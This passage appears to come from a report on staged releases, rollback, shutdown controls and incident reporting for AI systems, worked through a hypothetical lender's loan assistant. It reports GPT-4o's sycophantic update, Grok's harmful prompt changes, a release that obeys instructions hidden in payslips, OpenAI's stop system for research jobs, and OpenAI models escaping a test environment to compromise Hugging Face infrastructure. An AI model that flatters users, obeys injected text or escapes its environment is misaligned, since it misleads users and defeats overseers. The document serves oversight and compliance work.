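Utah may soon distinguish more sharply between these kinds of checking. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation from November 24. Under the draft, "meaningful review" would not include sampling, checks made after the patient has received the output, or review by a clinician with too little time or information to judge the case. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Nolla's. The distinction is sensible because operators can use samples to estimate how often the system is wrong, but a reviewer who examines a case before the output is released can stop a particular error. R-17, who upheld a refusal in 45 seconds without opening the payslips,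 might not meet the draft's standard.

If the lender wants to review fewer recommendations, it should set a number of cases to review rather than a percentage. A 10% sample gives it 2,000 cases a day, which have an 86% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 0.1% of applications. In a clinic with 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is 100 prescriptions, and the chance of including an equally common fault in a month is less than 10%. The lender should also tie each reduction to a release hash and return to full review when the release changes, since 500 good decisions by the old release are weak evidence about the new one.

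## Releasing changes in stages and rolling them back

Release `e215b8` passed the lender's gate in September, but its results did not rule out almost 150 more overturned recommendations a day in live use. Test sets also can't include future applications. The lender should therefore use the new release for a few applicants first and keep the old one, `a40c7d`, ready to switch back to.

### From a stored release to full traffic

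The lender first stores a copy of every part in the release's manifest, except the supplier's model, under the release hash. An engineer can check that the copies are complete by using the hash to start the release on an empty machine and running a few old loan applications through it.

The new release then runs alongside the old one, a practice engineers call shadow running. It receives a copy of every live application, but its recommendations go to a log, not to reviewers. Crashes, slow answers and wrong formats show up within hours. If the two releases disagree on 5% of applications, there are 1,000 disagreements a day, and checking both recommendations in 100 of them takes about 17 hours.

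A shadow release must not carry out its actions, because each applicant would then get a second letter. A second credit-file lookup might also leave a mark on the applicant's file, so the lender should give the shadow release the result that the old release's lookup returned. Shadow running roughly doubles the bill for model calls, and it cannot show how people would react to the new release. In a chatbot, the shadow conversation diverges from the real one after one turn, because the user's next message responds to the old release.

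Some companies let their own staff use a release before customers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

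In a canary release, the lender gives the new release a small share of real traffic and compares it with the old one. If the results are good, the lender increases the share in steps. The old release stays running throughout and for some weeks afterwards, so that an engineer can send traffic back to it by changing one routing setting. Rebuilding a dismantled release could take hours.

### The lender's canary

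The lender sends 5% of applications, or 1,000 a day, to the new release. The other 19,000 are the control group, and reviewers check every case in both groups. When the control group is k times as large as the canary, the number of canary cases needed is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise from 2% to 3% with 5% false alarms and 80% power, with k = 19:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0291 + 0.0010) / 0.01² ≈ 1,860

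The release test needed 3,010 cases for each release. The canary needs fewer because 19,000 control cases a day leave little uncertainty about the old release's rate.

The canary therefore takes two days. If the new release has an overturn rate of 3%, it makes about 20 extra errors in that time, compared with 400 if every applicant had received it. Reviewers catch these 20, so they only delay applicants. But reviewers miss other errors, as R-17 did. If they miss one for every four they catch, another five wrong recommendations reach applicants during the canary, compared with 100 in a full release.

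With 2,000 canary cases and a control rate of 2%, the lender should expect 40 overturned recommendations from a release as good as the current version and 60 from the bad one. Ending the canary at 53 or more would catch about five in six bad releases and stop an equally good one about 3% of the time. The lender also needs an earlier limit, so that a release with a 10% overturn rate doesn't run for two days. It could stop the canary if at least eight recommendations are overturned in the first 100 cases, which would happen about once in 900 attempts with an equally good release and about 80% of the time with a release at the 10% rate. The lender has to set both limits before the canary starts, because engineers who check every hour and stop at the first bad hour will raise many false alarms.

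The comparison is fair only if applicants are assigned to releases at random. The lender can assign applications by a hash of the application number, which also keeps an applicant on the same release throughout. One branch's customers may be younger or poorer than the rest, so sending only that branch's applications to the new release would be simpler but could skew the comparison. The same reviewers should handle both groups without knowing which release they are checking.

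Running the change on 25% of traffic for two days would then let the lender detect a rise of about 0.43 percentage points. Using 50% for two days would lower that only to 0.36 points while exposing twice as many people. The lender could therefore reasonably go from 25% straight to 100%, unless it wants to test the system under load.

A canary finds faults that are common and quick to measure. A fault in 0.1% of cases would appear about twice in 2,000 applications, and it may take three years to learn whether the new release approves people who cannot repay. Anthropic also tried its releases on small groups in 2025, but these trials did not catch the three faults in Claude.

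### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A small trial is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's stored memory of the user made the flattery worse.

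OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check. Results from prepared tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of these checks measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and its testers' unease, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

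| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | The rollout began |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout was complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | The full rollback began and took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

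The last row comes from The Decoder (2025). OpenAI says it needed the 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Even a company that still has the old model may therefore need a day to restore it.

The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of rating used to train the update. Better statistics would not have fixed this weakness. The lender could make the same mistake. If it trained a release on its reviewers' past decisions, the release might learn to write reasons that reviewers accept, and the overturn rate would fall while the recommendations got worse. The lender needs at least one measure that was not used to build the release, such as a check of the income figures against the payslips.

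OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those with personality and made-up answers, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer an optional early trial of some releases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

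There is little evidence that OpenAI kept these promises. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and the July 2026 pause in internal access was a similar decision. Both suggest that OpenAI is willing to hold a model back. Neither concerned sycophancy, and a harder case would be stopping a launch because testers had doubts, even though every metric looked good. OpenAI communicated badly within months of making the promises, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning.

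### Who may order a rollback

OpenAI's staff needed two days of evidence to be sure. The lender can shorten such delays by deciding in advance who may act and on what evidence.

| Evidence | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Filter events missing, or errors above a fixed limit | The software | Sends traffic back to the old release at once |
| 8 overturned recommendations in the first 100 canary cases, or 53 in 2,000 | The engineer on duty | Ends the canary |
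| More than 460 overturned recommendations, or 33 confirmed faults, in a day after full release | The manager on call, after the engineer's check | Orders a rollback |
| One case of grave harm, such as a letter with another applicant's data | Anyone on duty | Stops the assistant; the manager decides what follows |
| Experienced reviewers' doubts, with normal figures | The manager, within one working day | Rolls back, pauses the widening or continues, and records the reason |

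Rolling back a release should require less evidence than expanding it. If the lender stops a canary unnecessarily, it loses a few days, but a bad release left in place affects hundreds of applications a day. After a rollback, the new release must pass the release gate before the lender deploys it again, and the lender keeps a copy of it for investigators.

### What has to go back together

An engineer who restores only the old prompt creates an untested combination of parts. It is easy to overlook how these parts depend on one another.

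| Part | What can go wrong if it stays behind |
|---|---|
| Weights | The old prompt contains workarounds for the old model, and the new model may follow them too literally |
| System prompt | The new prompt refers to a tool that the old release does not have |
| Search index | The index stores documents as lists of numbers from a particular model, and another model's numbers do not match them |
| Tool definitions | The old release sends "income" where the new calculator expects "net_income" |
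| Stored memory | The old release reads notes that the faulty one wrote |

Memory is the hardest part to roll back because it keeps growing after the release. Suppose the assistant saves notes on applications that are waiting for documents, and the new release has noted an income of €2,450 for someone who earns €2,850. After a rollback, the old release would use the wrong figure and repeat the error. Restoring last week's notes would remove the mistake, but also the notes on everything applicants have sent since. If each note includes the hash of the release that wrote it, the lender can set aside the faulty release's notes and have the old release rebuild them from the original documents.

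Some changes should not be rolled back. If a new law lowered the maximum debt ratio from 40% to 35% last week, the old release would still apply the 40% limit and recommend unlawful loans. Security repairs and password withdrawals should also stay in place. In these cases, the lender has to combine the old release with the required change, which creates a new release with a new hash. This new release needs at least a short test, which the lender can prepare for by running the old release with each required change as it arrives.

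### Effects that a rollback cannot undo

A rollback affects later applications, but it does not undo letters the assistant has already sent, loans the lender has paid out, or refusals that have made people look elsewhere.

The lender can at least find everyone affected, because each trace includes the release hash. Suppose the bad release ran at full traffic for two days. The lender runs the old release on the 40,000 stored applications and has people decide again wherever the two recommendations differ. If 5% differ, people have to review 2,000 cases, which takes 167 hours at five minutes each. After a two-day canary, they would have to review 100 cases, which takes about eight hours. This comparison misses errors that both releases make, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the releases agree.

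Reviewers should decide on the facts as they were on the original date, and a new decision needs a suitable remedy:

- **Wrong refusal.** The lender offers the loan on the original terms and considers compensation if the applicant has meanwhile borrowed elsewhere at a higher price.
- **Wrong approval.** The lender usually cannot take back a signed loan. Under EU consumer-credit law the borrower has 14 days to withdraw, so a prompt warning helps. After that, the lender can offer lower instalments over a longer period.
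- **Wrong payment.** The lender can ask for the money back, but it may have to wait or write it off.
- **Disclosed data.** A correction does not make the recipient forget. The lender has to inform the people concerned where data-protection law requires it.

Delaying an action that cannot be undone is better than trying to repair the damage afterwards. During the canary, the lender could send approvals at once but hold the roughly 600 refusal letters until the two days are over. Refused applicants would wait a little longer to hear, but the lender could correct a wrong refusal before anyone received it. Similarly, an agent that makes payments could prepare each payment and let a person or a timer release it.

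### Control of prompt changes at xAI

OpenAI softened GPT-4o's behaviour overnight by changing the system prompt, long before it restored the old model. Anyone who can edit a system prompt can also do damage just as quickly, as happened with the Grok chatbot three times in 2025.

In February, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI, which makes Grok, blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). On May 14 somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent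 employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI traced the posts to a July 7 update to code that ran before the model. The update added outdated instructions to the prompt. Engineers experimented to identify the harmful lines, which included an instruction to follow the tone of the post Grok was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched Grok off on X.

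Publishing the prompt could not have prevented this, because the added text came from another part of the software. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed the published instructions a few days earlier, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

The lender should apply its controls to the whole text that reaches the model. Engineers keep the prompt in a version-control system, a second person approves each change, and only the release software can write to the live system. Before each model call, the software calculates the hash of the prompt's fixed part and blocks the call if the hash differs from the one in the manifest. When engineers change other code, the release software should assemble a sample prompt with the old code and again with the new code,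 then show reviewers any difference. This comparison would probably have exposed xAI's outdated instructions before launch.

### Choosing between rollback and the alternatives

A company with a faulty release can also fix forward, which means releasing a new version that repairs the fault. It can switch off one feature or shut down the whole product.

| Response | Suits | Main drawback | Example |
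|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A fault that the old release does not have | Removes the new release's improvements too | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Fixing forward | A small fault with a known cause, or one that the old release shares | Engineers test the repair in haste | Grok 4's prompt, July 2025 |
| Switching off a feature | Harm from one part of the product | Users lose that part | Grok's replies on X, July 8, 2025 |
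| Full shutdown | No safe release, an unknown cause of serious harm, or a legal order | Everyone has to wait | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

Willison (2025) describes how xAI fixed a fault in Grok 4. When users asked the model for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI added an instruction telling the model to rely on its own analysis and published the change. This is a sensible way to fix a narrow fault, but a new instruction can have side effects, as Anthropic found with the one that limited the length of Claude Code's answers.

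OpenAI used two of these responses, a prompt change on Sunday night and a rollback on Monday. The prompt change quickly reduced the harm while engineers prepared the rollback, which was slower but more reliable.

The choice is harder when the old release is unsafe. Suppose `a40c7d` follows instructions hidden in payslips and `e215b8` fixed this, but `e215b8` also raises the overturn rate to 3%. A rollback would end the 200 extra errors a day but let fraudsters use hidden instructions again. Reviewers already catch those 200 errors, so the lender should probably keep the new release, add reviewers and fix the errors in a later release. If attacks were the more serious problem in both releases, it could stop accepting uploaded documents and ask for payslips another way. The release software should block the restoration of any release marked unsafe, because the engineer on duty may not remember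 why the lender replaced it.

The lender also needs a plan for shutting the assistant down. If R-17's 45 seconds is typical, reviewers spend 250 hours a day on 20,000 recommendations. Without the assistant, they could decide only 3,000 applications in that time, at five minutes each, and the backlog would grow by 17,000 a day. The lender could keep a simple scoring formula as a backup, but under the AI Act the formula may also be a high-risk system that needs its own tests and records. Without a backup, the lender has to choose which applicants come first and tell the rest how long they will wait.

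### Stopping within 35 seconds

Stopping a system can be much quicker than restoring an earlier one. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system that tracks the jobs in which its researchers run models, such as training, testing and data processing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the company repeated this figure in its safety statement of November 18. The statement also says that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training. Olivier's *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop, which gave the company reason to improve its procedures.

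凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The 35-second delay occurs because that software stores permissions briefly instead of looking them up for every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, every request fails until Control Room is working again.

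The figure applies to research jobs, not to public services such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI says have their own arrangements for taking a model down. It also measures only the time until the model stops producing output, and a program that the model started earlier may keep running.

The lender could copy the design by having its software check a stop list before each model call. The assistant makes about 60,000 calls a day, so a 35-second delay would let through about 24 calls, enough to process eight applications. The mail system should check the same list, because a letter already in the queue can go out without another model call. Like OpenAI, the lender has to decide what happens when the list is unavailable, and for loan decisions, waiting is safer than continuing without a working stop.

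### When the supplier takes a model away

A rollback fails if the supplier no longer offers the old model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users complained that this disrupted their routines, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. OpenAI restored the old model for Plus subscribers. Heath (2025) reports in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, called the sudden removal "a miss" and that the company said it would give notice in future.

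OpenAI kept that promise the next time, but gave only 15 days' notice. On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but many of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). GPT-4o remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

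Fifteen days' notice would be too short for the lender. It first has to adapt its prompt and repeat the release test, and the staged release then takes six days, with two of shadow running, two at 5% and two at 25%. The lender should negotiate at least three months' notice and avoid relying on any model with an announced end date.

A contract offers no protection when a government orders a model's withdrawal. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department covering its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company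 had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

Customers had a few hours at most before they lost access to Fable 5. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it received its last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. In Anthropic's own products, open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new ones ran on the customer's default model or on the older Claude Opus 4.8. Companies that called Fable 5 through the API received an error and had to switch models themselves, as 9to5Mac reports.

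Anthropic objected that the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that developers could hardly release any new model under that standard. Outsiders cannot fully judge the objection because the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. According to S&P Global (2026), the official responsible for export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

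In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the government acted after Anthropic had added safeguards. Fable 5 may therefore have answered differently after it returned, so customers who had tested it before it went offline in June needed to test it again.

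If the lender had built its assistant on Fable 5, the new release and the previous one might both have depended on the missing model, and neither could have run. Switching automatically to Opus 4.8 would have kept applications moving, but on a combination the lender had never tested. The lender should therefore keep a complete, tested release that uses another supplier's model, and send it a few applications every day to check that it still works. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record when access stopped and which substitute they used, and the release hash in each event provides both.

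### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes planned in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so the lender can make a change it described in advance without a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined and documented at the start.

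The lender can use its first assessment, due by December 2027, to list the changes it expects and the tests that each must pass.

| Change | In the plan? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt, within the gate's limits | Yes | No new assessment |
| Next version of the same supplier's model, after the full release test and canary | Yes | Probably none |
| A different supplier's model | No | Probably a new assessment, because accuracy and robustness may change |
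| Refusals without human review | No | New assessment |
| Use of the assistant to select tenants | No | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

If a change is substantial, the assessment has to come before the canary, because the canary gives the new release's recommendations to 1,000 real applicants a day. The Act has a separate procedure for testing unfinished high-risk systems on real people, but it requires an approved plan and, as a rule, the participants' informed consent.

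US law has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan goes through the usual review.

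The FDA reviews the plan before it takes effect, whereas a lender in the EU assesses itself. A lender could write "improvements to the model" into its plan and then claim to have foreseen almost any change. A supervisor would probably not accept that wording, and a plan with named parts, numerical limits and tests would be much easier to defend. The FDA's three headings do not bind a lender, but they are a good model for such a plan.

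### Whether an old release needs a new assessment

The Act does not specify whether the lender must reassess a release it has already assessed if it returns to it, and no authority seems to have answered the question publicly.

The argument against a new assessment is that the provider has already shown that the earlier release complies. Rolling back to it restores compliance, which Article 20 requires of a provider with a faulty system. A compulsory assessment would also delay the fix and encourage companies to leave a bad release running while they completed the paperwork.

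However, the earlier assessment covered a particular combination under the conditions at the time. Since then, the supplier may have changed the model behind the same name, a new legal limit may have replaced part of the lending policy, or the lender may have found a fault in the old release. In each case, the restored release differs from the one the lender assessed, or the assessment was wrong.

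The most defensible reading is that restoring an earlier release unchanged needs no new assessment if the initial assessment lists rollback as a planned change. The lender should state in that assessment which releases qualify and for how long, for instance those it has used in the past 90 days and not marked as unsafe. Within hours of rolling back, it can run the 200 stored applications and the 300 from people with several jobs, and compare the results with the release's earlier scores. If they match, it records the reason for the rollback and continues using the release. If they do not, it treats the restored release as new, and human reviewers handle applications until the release passes the gate.

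## Using the evidence in incident reports, audits and drills

After a rollback, the lender still has to repair the harm and explain the fault to its supervisor. It needs records for both that it made before anyone knew something was wrong. A hypothetical incident in March 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to credit scoring, shows which records it needs.

### One incident, hour by hour

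A new release, `c93f1a`, handled 5% of applications for two days and 25% for the next two. It passed both stages and took over all traffic at the start of Tuesday, March 7. While preparing the release, an employee had shortened the income guide in the retrieval data and deleted a section on state benefits, so the assistant leaves maternity allowance out of applicants' income.

The automatic checks are not triggered. Only about 40 applicants a day, or 0.2%, receive the allowance, so wrong refusals among them barely change the overturn rate. The grader compares the income figure with the payslips, but the allowance appears in a separate letter from the benefits office. The first signs are two phone calls from applicants who noticed the income figure in their refusal letters, one on Tuesday afternoon and one on Wednesday morning.

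| Wednesday, March 8 | Step | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Alert | The complaints handler takes the second call, finds Tuesday's call in the register and informs the engineer on duty |
| 09:50 | Confirmation | The engineer finds the same release hash and income guide in both traces, then runs each stored input 20 times on each release. The new release leaves out the allowance in all 40 runs, the old one in none |
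| 10:05 | Containment | The manager on call holds all refusal letters in the mail queue |
| 10:10 | Preservation | Engineers put a legal hold on every trace from `c93f1a`, copy the release to read-only storage and send the latest tree head to the auditor |
| 10:40 | Notice | The manager tells the supervisor that the lender is about to roll back |
| 10:48 | Rollback | An engineer changes the routing setting and checks the release hash in new traces |
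| 11:30 | Count | Engineers search the traces, and reviewers decide the affected cases again |
| 16:30 | Report | The lender sends the supervisor a first, incomplete report |
| Thursday | Remedy | Staff phone the applicants, offer the loans on the original terms and ask about losses |

The lender starts the count by using the release hash to find the applications that the new release processed. By 10:48 there were 41,000: 2,000 at 5%, 10,000 at 25%, 20,000 on Tuesday and 9,000 on Wednesday. Of these, 82 include maternity allowance, and the assistant recommended declining 34 of the 82. Reviewers had already overturned 7 of those recommendations. They decide the other 27 applications again in a little over two hours and approve 23. Three of the 23 refusal letters were still in the queue, so 20 people had received a wrong refusal. The number may rise, because the deleted section also covered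 sick pay and the lender has not yet searched for applications that include it.

Each step depends on a particular field, and some gaps are much worse than others.

| Question | Record that answers it | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which applications did the faulty release handle? | Release hash in every event | The lender has to search all 109,000 applications from the period, because both releases ran side by side for four days |
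| What caused the error? | Version and passages of the income guide | Engineers see a wrong income but can only guess why |
| Which income did the model use? | Arguments of the affordability calculator | Staff have to work out the income again from each applicant's documents |
| Who received a refusal? | Mail system's confirmation | The lender cannot separate the 20 people who got a letter from the three who did not |
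| Could the reviewers have noticed? | What the review screen showed | The lender cannot tell whether human oversight failed or never had a chance |
| When did the lender know? | Time of each complaint | The lender cannot prove that it reported on time |

Engineers could partly replace a missing hash by recalculating which applications went to the canary, if somebody had kept the assignment rule and the times when its share changed. Tallam designs for such gaps, so that investigators with only part of the evidence can still set limits on what a system could have done. For example, if a record shows that an agent had no permission to send letters, and the controls worked, investigators can conclude that it sent none even if the mail log is missing.

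### When the lender must report

According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidance, a serious incident under the AI Act involves death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Under EU equality law, treating someone less favourably because of maternity is sex discrimination, including in access to services such as loans. The lender should therefore treat the 20 refusals as a serious incident.

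artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. If somebody has died, the limit is 10 days. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. A lender with customers in several countries should check that definition on the first day.

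The 15 days are an outer limit, not preparation time. The lender's engineer had shown a causal link by about 10:00 on Wednesday, so waiting until the last day would breach the duty to report immediately. The starting date is also open to dispute, because a supervisor could argue that the lender became aware on Tuesday, when the first applicant called, which would move the limit from March 23 to March 22.

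Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. In its first report, the lender can describe the release, the cause, the 20 known refusals and the rollback, and say that the search for sick pay continues. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. After reporting, the lender must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

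A regulated lender normally reports to its national financial supervisor. The EU's AI Office receives reports on many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but the amended text on EUR-Lex makes an exception for systems from supervised financial institutions. Article 73 also narrows the duty for companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, and the draft guidance explains how the different duties interact, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Banks, for instance, already report major IT incidents. Under the AI Act, companies with such equivalent duties need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties, which include the maternity case, so it must still be reported.

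The 2026 reform postponed part of the Act, but not the reporting duty or the monitoring duty, as *Article 113* shows. Even so, the reporting duty probably takes practical effect for the lender only in December 2027.

### Rolling back without destroying evidence

Article 20 requires a provider to correct a non-compliant system immediately. Article 73 forbids the provider from carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, "prior to informing the competent authorities of such action". A provider that rolls back a system within minutes, before informing the authorities, may therefore comply with Article 20 but breach Article 73.

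Read strictly, the limit applies to investigations and not to corrections such as a rollback. But engineers usually investigate and repair at the same time, and a supervisor who can no longer examine the faulty release is unlikely to accept that distinction. The Act requires the provider only to inform the authority first, not to get its permission. The lender gave notice at 10:40 and rolled back at 10:48, so it complied under either reading.

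Keeping a frozen copy of the faulty release removes most of the remaining conflict. Rolling back by rerouting traffic leaves that release intact, so the lender can keep every part it controls, including the stored memory, in read-only storage. It should also store the logs there, including the alerts and the engineer's 80 test runs. Rebuilding the index, restarting a server before it has saved its logs, or cleaning up the assistant's notes destroys evidence.

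Because the lender cannot freeze the supplier's model, the engineer runs the stored inputs before the rollback and keeps every answer. The lender should also ask the supplier to preserve its records of those requests.

During the half hour it takes to preserve the evidence, about 420 applications arrive, and perhaps one comes from somebody with maternity allowance. The manager has already held the refusal letters, so that person does not receive a wrong decision. If the fault could injure someone, the operator should stop the system at once and preserve the evidence afterwards, since switching a system off does not alter it as long as nothing deletes its memory.

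Evidence of an accident can disappear quickly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and because nobody switched it off in time, it recorded over the accident.

### Deadlines for developers of the largest models

American rules on incidents apply to companies such as the lender's supplier, not to the lender. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

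New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents, starting January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the state opened a registration portal on November 10. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

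| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Determination that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | No fixed period |
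| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later for severe incidents | Awareness |

New York's reporting period is one-fifth as long as California's, but the two periods start at different moments. Under the governor's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A developer that took two weeks to reach that conclusion could still report on time in New York on day 17, while California's period might have ended on day 15. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids much of this problem by requiring a short warning first. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives September 11, 2026,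 as the start date for those duties. They would not cover an assistant that the lender uses only internally.

The New York and California laws concern harm on a larger scale, and twenty wrongly refused loans would not count under either. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a catastrophic risk under the New York law as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Critical safety incidents also include loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, if someone is hurt. California adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

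The reports required in both states contain only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could file a correct report and then delete the traces. The EU's AI Office has a power that would help here. It can order companies it supervises to retain all data it considers necessary to assess compliance.

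The public will learn little from these reports. New York exempts them from its public-records law. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The state laws may not last in their present form. A draft federal bill would override state rules on model development for three years, although nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) appeared in December.

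In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, but argue that the EU AI Act may not cover similar incidents in future. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices. Complete first reports would have given the Commission most of this information.

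### How an auditor tests the mechanisms

The lender's incident policy tells an auditor only what the lender intends to do, so the auditor has to run the mechanisms and time them to find out whether the lender can do it.

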